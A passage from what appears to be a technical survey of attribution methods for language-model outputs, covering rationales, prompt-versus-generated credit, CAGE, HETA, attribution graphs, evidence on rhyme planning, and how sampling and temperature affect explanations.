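Another remedy is to make the model familiar with incomplete prefixes. Vafa and colleagues did this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with word dropout, which trains the model to predict the next word from prefixes with words randomly removed. With enough training, the prediction from an incomplete prefix approaches the average over everything that could fill the gaps. Fine-tuning reduced GPT-2's tendency to repeat "the" and didn't harm its predictions from complete text.

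A rationale is the smallest set of words from which the model still makes the target its top prediction. Finding this set is impractical for long texts, so a greedy method is used instead. It starts with no words, repeatedly adds the one that raises the target's probability most, and stops when the target becomes the top prediction. Suppose the target is "bark" and the set so far contains only "dogs". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry" and 0.04 for "The", so the method adds "loud".

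In a sentence about the Supreme Court rejecting a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty, the method selected "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to explain the word "constitutionality", and left out "on Tuesday". Vafa and colleagues report that, across tests on language modelling and translation, greedy rationales were smaller and more faithful than those from gradient and attention methods, and closer to the words people chose.

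A rationale shows which words are enough for a prediction, but not how much each contributed, and several sufficient sets may be equally small. Because of the fine-tuning, the explanation also describes a modified model, which may rely on different words than the original even if both are equally accurate on complete text. If the deployed model already uses word dropout, the explanation would describe the model people use.

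## Whether credit goes to the prompt or to the text already generated

A language model reads its own earlier words as input, so an attribution can give credit for a new word to the prompt or to the answer so far. Crediting the model's own words can be correct, since they help predict the next one, but it doesn't tell a user which part of the prompt mattered. An analyst can keep the generated text fixed and divide the score among the prompt tokens alone. Some researchers prefer to trace the credit given to generated words back to the prompt. The main objection is that tracing follows only the words the model wrote, although a different prompt might have produced different ones.

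### Three questions about the same answer

Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ the generated tokens. The model gives each new token a probability $p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the generated prefix. Each $y_t$ is an output at one step and part of the input at every later step, unlike a classifier's output, which never returns as input. Nguyen argues that a request to explain the output could therefore mean any of three questions. To write them down, let $s_t(x,y_{<t})$ be the score of $y_t$, and let $x^\circ$ and $y^\circ_{<t}$ be the prompt and the generated prefix with their tokens absent.

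**Local next-token attribution** shows which tokens of the whole prefix helped to predict $y_t$. It divides the following difference among prompt tokens and generated tokens alike:

$$s_t(x,y_{<t})-s_t(x^\circ,y^\circ_{<t})$$

**Prompt-conditioned attribution** shows which prompt tokens helped, given what the model had already written. The generated tokens stay in place in every run and can't receive credit:

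$$s_t(x,y_{<t})-s_t(x^\circ,y_{<t})$$

**Span-level attribution** shows which prompt tokens supported a whole generated passage. It adds up the prompt's effect on each token, with log-probability as the score:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log p(y_t\mid x^\circ,y_{<t})\bigr]$$

In Nguyen's example, a prompt asks for a French translation of "The dog is black." The model writes "Le chien est noir", and the target is "noir". In this illustration, a local attribution concentrates on "Le chien est", and a prompt-conditioned one concentrates on "black".

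The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Suppose an analyst can remove "French" and "black" from the prompt and can also remove "Le chien est" as a unit. The table gives the log-odds of "noir".

| Prompt words present | With "Le chien est" | Without "Le chien est" |
|---|---|---|
| "French" and "black" | 3 | −4 |
| "black" only | 3 | −12 |
| "French" only | −1 | −7 |
| Neither | −1 | −12 |

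In a local attribution, the Shapley values are 9.5 for "Le chien est", 3 for "French" and 2.5 for "black". They add up to 15, the difference between 3 and −12. If "Le chien est" stays in place, only the middle column is used. "Black" then receives 4 and "French" receives 0, because "Le chien est" already makes the language clear. "Black" now ranks above "French", and the total falls from 15 to 4.

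A span-level attribution gives a third result. Removing "French" might lower the log-probability of "Le" by 5 and leave the other three words almost unchanged. Removing "dog" might lower the log-probability of "chien" by 2.5. Removing "black" lowers the log-probability of "noir" by 1.3, since the log-odds of "noir" fall from 3 to −1. "French" now ranks first because it determined the language of the whole answer.

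### Measurements on short answers

In Nguyen's integrated-gradients experiment on OLMoE, the generated prefix received an average of 29% of the absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10%, and the formatting tokens mentioned earlier 36%. If we leave out the formatting tokens, the generated prefix received 45% of the rest. The first token of an answer has no generated prefix, so the prefix's share must be above average at some later positions.

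For the prompt-conditioned version, Nguyen used the generated tokens' real embeddings in the baseline too. These embeddings stayed constant along the path, so their attribution was exactly zero. This change gave the rank correlation of 0.63 mentioned earlier, and on average only 56% of the top five prompt tokens stayed the same.

Some of this change may be numerical error, since OLMoE's router causes jumps along both paths. The experiment also tests only one method on short answers, so the percentages may not hold for long ones.

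### The self-attribution fallacy

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading a local attribution as if it described the role of the prompt. The main example is a summary that contains a word with no basis in the source. Suppose an article reports that a bridge over a river has reopened after repairs, but the model's summary begins "The bridge reopened after a flood". A local attribution for "flood" gives most of the credit to "after a" and little to the article, so an editor might conclude that the article had nothing to do with the error.

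A high local attribution to "after a" doesn't show that the article had little effect on the choice of "flood". Those words make many nouns likely, including "storm" and "delay", and the local attribution mixes this general effect with whatever favoured "flood" in particular. If the analyst keeps "The bridge reopened after a" fixed and divides the score among the words of the article, "river" might prove to have raised "flood" considerably. The two attributions also suggest different remedies. As Nguyen points out, the local one directs attention to how the model continues its own text, and the other to a passage of the source.

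An analyst can make the opposite mistake with a prompt-conditioned attribution. Some word in the article will always rank first, even if removing the whole article would change the log-odds of "flood" by only 0.1. A tool that converts the scores to percentages could then show "river" with 80% of the credit, even though the article hardly mattered. Reporting the total change next to the percentages avoids this.

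### How dependence shifts as the answer grows

The choice between these attributions matters more as the answer gets longer. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, traced each generated token's logit, minus the average logit across the vocabulary, to features inside the model's feed-forward blocks. They added up the absolute contributions from prompt positions and from generated positions. They used Qwen3-4B and five sampled answers for each of 40 prompts from AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. Prompt positions contributed most of the total at first. The two totals became about equal near the 25th generated token, and by the 30th, generated positions contributed roughly 55%.

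In a related measurement, the prompt's total contribution at the 31st generated token was still more than half of its peak, which came at the first or second token. The prompt's share of the credit falls partly because each new token adds another possible source of credit.

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, studied the prompt's influence over longer texts by placing two different prompts before the same human-written continuation. Any difference between the model's internal states later in the text therefore had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, this difference shrank roughly as $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha=0.6$, the difference falls by about a third when the text doubles in length and by about three quarters when it grows tenfold.

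Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions on the network, the difference must eventually fall about as fast as $1/t$, apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed text, the prompt's effect on the next token's probability then approaches zero. For trained networks, the constants in the proof are so large that the bound is not useful at the lengths Xiang measured. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026), which rescored the same generated poems under different prompts, instead fits an exponential decay that levels off at a nonzero value. The fit covers positions 10 to 100, where a slow power law would look much the same.

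A prompt can influence later tokens by changing which words the model writes, but these experiments concern the influence that remains when the text is the same. Xiang divides this remaining influence into a direct path, in which a later position attends to the prompt, and a relay path, in which it attends to intermediate tokens whose internal states already contain information about the prompt. When models wrote freely, their text still revealed the language of the prompt. When the continuation was held the same, the trace of that language in the internal states faded about as fast as the trace of a one-word change. This suggests that the written text carries much of a prompt's lasting influence. Xiang notes that the theorem alone doesn't establish this, since many small effects outside the text could add up over a long answer.

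### Direct and indirect influence

A prompt-conditioned attribution leaves out the influence a prompt has through the words it causes the model to write. Suppose the prompt is "Each box holds 4 pens. Tom has 3 boxes. He gives away 5 pens. How many are left?" and the model writes "Tom starts with 12 pens. After giving away 5, he has 7 left. The answer is 7."

Changing "3 boxes" to "2 boxes" while keeping "12 pens" might lower the probability of the "7" in the second sentence only from 0.97 to 0.93, because the model mostly relies on the 12 it has already written. If the model rewrites its answer after the change, it will probably write "8 pens", and the probability of "7" will drop to about 0.01. The direct effect of "3" is 0.04 and its total effect is about 0.96. The remaining 0.92 comes from the change in the intermediate number.

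In general, with $z$ for the intermediate text and $y$ for the target,

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Changing the prompt can alter both factors, but keeping the generated text fixed measures only the second, for a single $z$. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for models that reason about images, where evidence in an image can contribute to an answer directly or through intermediate reasoning tokens.

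### CAGE

Context Attribution via Graph Explanations (CAGE), a method that Walker and Ewetz published in December 2025, estimates indirect influence from ordinary attributions. Most earlier methods computed an attribution for each generated token, discarded the credit to other generated tokens and added up what remained for the prompt. CAGE keeps the discarded credit and passes it back:

1. Compute an attribution for every generated unit over everything before it, with any existing method. The units can be tokens, but the experiments use sentences to save time.
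2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each unit's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Treat the results as a graph, with an arrow from each earlier unit to each later one and the score as the arrow's weight.
5. For each path from a prompt unit to the target, multiply the weights along it. Add up the products for all paths.

If the target consists of several units, CAGE repeats the last step for each and adds the results.

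The pen problem has three relevant prompt sentences, P1 to P3, and three generated sentences, G1 to G3. Suppose the raw scores for G2 are −0.5 for P1, 0 for P2, 2 for P3 and 3 for G1. Setting the negative score to zero and dividing by 5 gives 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The full graph might be:

| Generated sentence | P1 (4 pens per box) | P2 (3 boxes) | P3 (gives away 5) | G1 | G2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
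| G1: "Tom starts with 12 pens." | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – | – |
| G2: "After giving away 5, he has 7 left." | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| G3: "The answer is 7." | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

P1 has no direct arrow to G3, but two paths connect them. The path through G1 alone contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the path through G1 and G2 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so P1 receives 0.29. P2 receives the same amount. P3 receives 0.1 directly and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 through G2, for a total of 0.42. The older approach would give P3 only its direct 0.1 and give P1 and P2 nothing.

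With the weights in a square matrix $A$ that has a row and a column for every unit, one formula covers all paths:

$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. $A$ contains the direct arrows, $A^2$ the paths with one stop, $A^3$ those with two, and so on. The series ends because arrows only point forward in the text.

### Tests of CAGE

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with the older approach on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 3 models, using five attribution methods for the first step. Both approaches start from the same scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of the graph.

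One test used maths word problems with the distractor "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the relevant sentences. It measured the fraction of relevant sentences whose credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 combinations of model and method, with an average improvement of 40%. The largest improvement was from 0.196 to 0.458. But in 16 of the 20 combinations, CAGE gave fewer than half of the relevant sentences credit within that range.

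The measure rewards evenly spread credit, which is a weakness. With three relevant sentences and two distractors, giving each of the five sentences 20% of the credit would score a perfect 1, because the required range would be 17% to 50%. Adding up paths tends to spread credit over more sentences, which could account for part of CAGE's gain.

Deletion tests provide stronger support. Walker and Ewetz replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens in order of attribution and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. They used the maths problems, a task of listing facts from the prompt, and multi-step reasoning questions. In their main results, CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons. It improved by an average of 16% on the maths problems and 11% on the other two tasks, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.185 against 0.184.

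*Tokengeist* (2026) reports a similar advantage in multi-turn conversations. It finds the source of a statement by tracing each intermediate assistant reply back through that reply's context. With two of its scoring methods, tracing identified the links between turns more accurately than scoring all earlier turns at once, by 23 to 44 points on a 100-point scale. Among true sources two links back from the target, tracing gave a non-zero score to more than half, while scoring all turns at once did so for fewer than 20%.

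Tracing also helped when the scores came from text similarity alone, without access to the model. On one dataset, it raised the share of true sources found from 39.8% to 76.5%. Tracing is therefore useful for finding where information in a conversation came from, but success at this task doesn't show that the model relied on the links.

### What the normalisation hides

CAGE's arithmetic depends on weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz argue that negative scores would make products along a path change sign and cancel. They also report that results got substantially worse when they relaxed either rule. They describe the graph as a simplified model of influence, not a description of the network's internal computation.

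The rules still remove information. An instruction that made the target less likely gets no credit, however strong its effect. Dividing by the sum also hides how much the context mattered, because a sentence with a total score of 0.02 passes on as much credit as one with a total of 10.

In CAGE, every unit passes on all its credit, so the prompt always ends up with 100% of it. Even if the model drew the word "flood" from its general knowledge, CAGE would divide the full credit among the sentences of the prompt. In that case, ContextCite can give every source a low score, because it doesn't force its scores to sum to 1.

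The graph can also count the same influence twice. When an analyst removes P1 but keeps the words of G1, the model's internal states at G1 still change, which Xiang calls relay. This change counts towards P1's direct score for G2. But removing G1 also removes those internal states, so their effect counts towards G1's score too, and CAGE then passes part of that score back to P1.

### HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, also trace paths, but inside the single model run that predicts one token. HETA's score for token $i$ of the prefix is

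$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i)$$

The three parts are:

- $M_i$ follows attention from the target position back through the layers to token $i$ and weights it by the size of the information that each attention head passes on. The values for all tokens add up to 1.
- $S_i$ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient of the target's log-probability changes as the token's embedding changes. It comes from the Hessian, the table of second derivatives.
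- $I_i$ is the KL divergence between the next-token distributions before and after masking the token.

The analyst chooses the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Pramanik and colleagues include curvature because a gradient can be zero at a point, such as the top of a peak, where a larger change would still alter the score. Their own example, $\log(1+e^z)$ for very negative $z$, supports this less well, because its curvature there is as small as its gradient. At $z=-10$ both are about 0.000045.

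None of the three parts can be negative, so HETA doesn't show whether a token made the target more or less likely. Multiplying by $M_i$ also gives a token with little traced attention a low score, even if masking it changes the prediction a lot.

To test HETA, Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 texts, each with an irrelevant story passage, a science passage, and a question that the science passage answers. They subtracted the share of credit that fell on the story from the share that fell on the relevant words of the science passage. HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10 on four models, and the best of nine other methods scored 3.35 to 3.78. If the shares add up to 1, as the paper states, this difference can't exceed 1, so the published numbers must use some other scale. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking chose the relevant words, so the test measures how well the attributions agree with those choices.

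The target was always the first token of the answer, so no generated text came before it. The results don't show how HETA divides credit between the prompt and generated text. HETA does include generated tokens in the prefix, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote them. In Nguyen's terms, it is a local next-token attribution.

### What a chain leaves out

A prompt word can influence an intermediate step, and that step can influence the answer, without the word influencing the answer through that step. Multiplying weights along a chain assumes this cannot happen. Suppose the pen problem includes the instruction "Use digits", which raises the probability that the model writes "12" rather than "twelve" from 0.3 to 0.95. The probability of "7" as the result is 0.97 after either form of the number, but it falls to 0.2 if an analyst deletes the number.

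The instruction had no effect on the answer, because without it the model would usually have written "twelve" instead of "12" and still reached 7. Chaining the two effects would still give the instruction considerable credit, since removing the instruction lowers the log-odds of "12" by 3.8 and removing "12" lowers the log-odds of "7" by 4.9. The chain fails because it compares "12" with a missing number instead of with what the model would have written in its place.

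Large units cause a related error. Suppose the prompt adds that Tom is 9 years old, and G1 becomes "Tom, who is 9, starts with 12 pens." If 58% of the credit for the answer passes through G1, and the prompt's sentence about his age receives 30% of the credit for G1, then that sentence receives 17% of the credit for the answer. The answer depends on the 12 and not on the age, but the graph treats G1 as one unit. Using tokens as units would reduce this problem but would take much more computation.

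CAGE's deletion tests can't reliably detect either error, because they measure the probability of the text the model originally wrote. The probabilistic score of Shilpika and colleagues has the same limit, because it concerns only the one response the model produced.

To measure the total effect, an analyst has to sample new answers to each version of the prompt, as in the earlier Paris example. Nguyen treats this as a different question from how well a prompt supports the original text. Cho and colleagues show why sampling several answers can be informative even when the prompt stays the same. They collected 500 distinct answers from Qwen3-8B to each question and grouped them by meaning and by the prompt features that supported them. When asked who sang a particular song, the model named Gloria Gaynor, Dusty Springfield, The Highwaymen and others. An attribution for any one of these names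 could show which prompt words supported it, but not that the model had no settled answer.

*Beyond the Opening* (2026) finds that the first token of a model's reasoning, such as "First" or "Okay", influences how long the reasoning becomes, and that this influence persists beyond the text immediately after it. A prompt change that seems to affect only the opening word could therefore lengthen or shorten the reasoning and introduce intermediate steps that don't appear in the original answer.

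## What a token-level explanation says about how text is generated

A language model writes one token at a time, and its next-token probabilities determine the probability of every text it could write. Defenders of token-level explanations conclude that explaining each next token explains the writing. Sceptics reply that a list of influential tokens doesn't describe the computation that turned those tokens into a prediction, and that some of the computation at one step may help produce a word several steps later. Experiments on models' internal computation support both objections, although models differ greatly in how far ahead they prepare a word. An attribution also explains only a token's probability, while the choice of that token may depend on a random draw.

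### What the chain rule covers

The defence relies on the chain rule, which gives the probability of a text by multiplying the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that this holds for any distribution over texts, so a good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any such distribution, including one over texts whose writers planned the ending first. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't stop a model from producing a line that leads up to its last word.

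The chain rule uses the model's probabilities after every possible prefix. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³ prefixes of ten tokens. An attribution covers one prefix and the altered versions that the method tries. Even attributing every token in a response covers only the prefixes of that response and their altered versions.

The chain rule describes a network's probabilities, not how the network computes them. Suppose one network has memorised an answer and another works it out in two steps, but both give the same probabilities after every prefix. Leave-one-out and Shapley values would be identical for the two networks, because these methods use only the probabilities.

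A task from Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper illustrates the problem. The prompt describes a graph in which several paths lead out from a starting point, and it names the end of one path as the goal. The model has to list the points along that path. The first step is hard because the model must work out which path to take, but each later step only requires finding the connection that begins at the previous point. During training, teacher forcing always supplies the correct previous point, so a model can learn to look up connections without learning to choose a path. A transformer and Mamba, a network with a different design, both failed this way, even on new graphs of the kind they had trained on.

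An attribution for one of the later points would correctly credit the previous point and the matching connection. Someone who read a series of these attributions might conclude that the model had already computed the route to the goal, when it had only followed a path from one point to the next.

### Influence and mechanism

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised that answer, or it might first identify the state as Texas. An attribution over the prefix wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, since it would probably credit "Dallas" and "capital" in both cases. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" wouldn't distinguish them either, since the model could also have memorised "Sacramento".

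In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate step inside the network. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to substitute for the network's feed-forward blocks. The transcoder has 30 million units, called features, and only a few are active on any given text. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then drew an attribution graph, which traces a prediction back through the active features to the tokens of the prompt.

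The graph for "Austin" contained a path from "Dallas" through Texas features and a more direct shortcut. To test the first path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features from the Oakland prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. No attribution over the prefix could have included the Texas step, because the word "Texas" doesn't appear in the prefix.

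Asking the model how it got an answer cannot replace such an experiment. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. When they asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, in which you carry the 1. An attribution would correctly credit both numbers, but that result is consistent with either method.

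Defenders of leave-one-out can reply that attribution graphs also have serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. The transcoder also reproduces the original network imperfectly, so the researchers checked their conclusions by intervening in the original. Leave-one-out needs no substitute network, and it may be enough for someone who only wants to know which words to edit.

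### A sum over continuations

The probability of a next token already includes everything that could come after it. If $y_1$ is the next token and $z$ stands for a possible continuation after it, then

$$p(y_1\mid x)=\sum_z p(y_1,z\mid x)$$

The sum covers every complete text that begins with $y_1$. Suppose a model continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" 55% of the time, "an auditor" 10%, "a bookkeeper" 25% and "a clerk" 10%. The probability of "an" is then 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.65. An attribution would credit "financial records" for "an", but "an" is likely because of a noun that the model hasn't written yet.

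The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the earlier words, because they make a particular noun likely. This example suggests that explaining articles can be useful, though Amara and colleagues note that researchers often consider function words not worth explaining, on the assumption that they don't depend on earlier words.

The formula is a fact about probability that holds for any model, including one that learned a direct association between financial records and "an", so it doesn't prove that the network identified "accountant" before it wrote "an". It also holds for models that make mistakes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) reports that smaller models can compute that one dog remains and still write "there are 1 dog". In such a model, the probability of "are" still equals the total probability of the continuations that begin with "are", most of which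 are ungrammatical.

To test whether models select the noun before the article, Hanna and Ameisen examined five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" when it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The researchers then searched for features that represent the coming noun and were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly done so. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had failed to write it, but multiplying random features did not. Neither change had much effect on "a", which is the models' default.

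A feature for "accountant" might raise the logit of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the noun features while holding all other features constant. This made the effects much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, such as ones that promote "an". In these sentences, a word the model hasn't written yet helps determine the word before it.

### The rabbit and the line break

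An article and its noun are next to each other, so they give little evidence about whether a model prepares for words further ahead. Poetry is a better test, because a rhyme constrains the last word of a line long before the model reaches it. In 2024, before the poetry experiments, Wu, Morris and Levine studied whether models compute ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe that work as concerned with internal representations that don't help to predict the next token.

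Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break, where features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

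They then suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This changed the probability of the last word only at the line break. The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for "like", the fourth word of the line, where they promoted a comparison. With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line that ended in "a powerful habit" and contained no comparison.

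In a random sample of 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues added a feature for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The features can therefore control a line, but the success rate doesn't measure how often the model uses them without this intervention. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed some, or the model may not always choose its rhyme early.

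A prefix attribution would have revealed part of this. With "rabbit" as the target, removing "grab it" should lower the log-odds because the rhyme is gone, and removing "carrot" should lower them too. An analyst would correctly learn that the first line affects the last word of the second. With "like" as the target, "grab it" might also receive some credit, suggesting that the rhyme affects the middle of the line.

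The attribution would not show when the model selected "rabbit". A model that used the rhyme with "grab it" only at the last word could produce a very similar list. Deleting the line break wouldn't distinguish that model from one that selected "rabbit" earlier, because it would also remove the sign that a new line begins. The attribution for "like" couldn't identify "rabbit" as the reason either, since that word wasn't in the prefix yet.

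### Rhymes in other models

Whether other models do the same depends partly on what counts as planning. Hanna and Ameisen require that an internal representation of a future word cause the model both to write that word ("forward planning") and to write a context that suits it ("backward planning"). Finding the future word in the model's internal states isn't enough, because someone could also predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that model has no need to plan.

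Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for features that favoured a later word and whose suppression would remove that word and change both the next word and at least one word in between. No feature met all these conditions. Those that favoured "habit" had an effect only at the last step, so the model appears to have improvised. Claude and Gemma could therefore have similar attributions to "grab it" and still produce their rhymes differently.

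The same model did meet the criteria on some programming problems. As it wrote the comma before a sorting rule, a feature already favoured the "1" that appears later in the rule. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and no "1" followed. The missing "1" is weak evidence that the feature favoured that token specifically, because closing the bracket leaves no place for it. The feature may have favoured adding a sorting rule in general.

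Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning in Qwen3's couplets. In the larger models, features near the end of the second line cause the network to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first. When the researchers replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The middle of the second line changed too, but the new wording didn't make the models more likely to produce the new rhyme. With the replacement still in place, they produced it about as often after the original wording.

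In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states over lines ending in one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. One version of Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

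Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the line had prepared for the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the models to supply the missing word. The models chose a word with the right sound more often than chance, and about as often for steered lines as for ordinary ones. Topic could explain some of this, because lines that end in "-ight" may often be about night or stars, and a steering vector made from them could encode the topic as well as the sound.

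The line break seems to matter in only a few models. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the internal states at the line boundary in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, but activation patching showed that only Gemma 3 27B relied on that information.

The results that cast the most doubt on planning come from Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, who tested four models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When he added a feature for a rhyme word at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, the model opened 703 of 720 lines with that word. One line began with "Around" and still ended in "out", the rhyme the poem called for. Across 36 runs and 8,640 lines on the four model and transcoder combinations in this test, he found no sign that the intervention redirected the rhyme.

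Jacopin's features might have been the wrong ones, so he ran another test that didn't use features. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied the model's entire internal state at the line break from one poem into the other. Only 11 of 1,260 lines then switched to the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the copying. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. The two states at the line break differed, so they contained information about the rhyme word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

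These results are compatible with Maar's, because Jacopin's copying left the last word of the third line in place, and a model could still have read the rhyme from there. He calls his finding a boundary condition, not a refutation. He also corrected his earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), which had presented an effect just before the rhyme word as a replication of the Claude result. In the models he tested, intervening had an effect only next to the rhyme word.

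The studies show that many models carry information about a rhyme forward, and that in at least some of them this information influences the words before the rhyme. The studies differ on how common this influence is, partly because they test for it differently. The open models had at most 32 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

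### From probability to choice

An attribution explains why the network gave a token its probability. If the software then samples from the probabilities, the attribution doesn't explain why the software drew that token. In the Paris example, an analyst can work out which words in the prefix gave "the" its probability of 0.0445, but that attribution would be the same if the software had drawn "Paris", because the draw also depends on a random number that isn't part of the prefix.

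With "Paris" as the foil, the logit difference is −3, so an explanation of why the model wrote "the" instead of "Paris" would have to account for the model's preference for "Paris".

Amara and colleagues warn that a new random seed can change the sampled token and therefore the entire explanation. They recommend explanations that reflect the probabilities of all the leading candidate tokens, as attributions of the whole next-token distribution do.

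Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but a token's log-odds still don't determine whether it is chosen. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Greedy decoding picks the first, although its log-odds are −0.85. Log-odds compare a token's probability with the combined probability of all its competitors, while greedy decoding compares it with each competitor's separately. A chosen token therefore often has negative log-odds where many continuations are reasonable.

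Similarly, a word can have a large attribution without deciding the outcome. Removing "France" lowers the log-odds of "Paris" by 2, but "Paris" keeps a probability of 0.53, so greedy decoding would still select it. In the four-way example, a word that adds only 0.2 to the top token's logit could decide the choice, because that token is just 0.18 ahead of the next most likely tokens.

### Temperature

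A temperature of $T$ divides all logits, and therefore every logit difference, by the same number:

$$\log\frac{p_t^{(T)}}{p_f^{(T)}}=\frac{u_t-u_f}{T}$$

$p^{(T)}$ is the probability after dividing the logits by the temperature $T$. The scaled logit of "Paris" exceeds that of "Lyon" by 3 at temperature 1, by 6 at temperature 0.5 and by 1.5 at temperature 2, so "Paris" is about 20, 403 and 4.5 times as likely, respectively. With leave-one-out, Shapley values or integrated gradients, each input token's contribution to a logit difference scales by the same factor, so the ranking and proportions of the contributions stay the same.

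A token's log-odds against all other tokens aren't simply divided by the temperature, because temperature also changes the competitors' probabilities relative to one another. For "Paris", the log-odds are 2.14 at temperature 1, 5.24 at 0.5 and 0.54 at 2. The sign can also change. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of the token at 0.30 would rise to 0.75, and its log-odds would rise from −0.85 to 1.08.

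The temperature can even change the ranking of words in the prefix. Suppose removing word A changes the four logits from 5, 2, 2 and 1 to 5, 4, 1 and 1, and removing word B changes them to 5, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.2. The table shows how far the log-odds of "Paris" fall.

| Removed word | Fall at temperature 1 | Fall at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A (one strong competitor) | 1.23 | 3.25 |
| B (three moderate competitors) | 1.44 | 2.74 |

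Word B matters more at temperature 1, but word A matters more at temperature 0.5 because lowering the temperature gives more weight to the strongest competitor. To explain how often a deployed system writes a word, an analyst should therefore apply the system's temperature before computing log-odds.

Many systems also sample only from the most probable tokens, such as the top 50. A token outside that group cannot be chosen, however much its log-odds have risen. If "vodka" in SHAP's example stayed outside the top 50, the contribution of 2.65 from "Russian" would not change what the system writes at that step.

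### A wrong fact

Suppose a prompt includes a travel brochure, and the model answers that the capital of France is Lyon. With "Lyon" as the target and "Paris" as the foil, an attribution can show whether the brochure raised "Lyon" relative to "Paris", and by how much. An analyst can then confirm that the brochure caused the error by removing or rewording it, sampling several new answers, and checking whether the model now names Paris.

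If no part of the prompt favours "Lyon", the error probably comes from what the network learned or how it retrieves that knowledge. Attribution over the prefix can't locate this kind of fault. If a model answered "Sacramento" to the Dallas question, high credit for "Dallas" wouldn't show whether the model had placed Dallas in California or confused two capitals. Asking it separately which state contains Dallas is a quick check, though it may use a different process to answer that question.

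Intervening in the network is a firmer test. Jacopin's earlier paper on prolepsis used the difference between a model's internal states for France and for Germany to steer its answer from "Paris" towards "Berlin", and "Berlin" reached a probability of 39.3%. The same procedure failed for rhymes, with less than 0.5% for each of 20 rhyme groups. A method that works for facts may therefore fail on another kind of output, so a negative result needs a check that the method could have detected an effect.

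### A refusal

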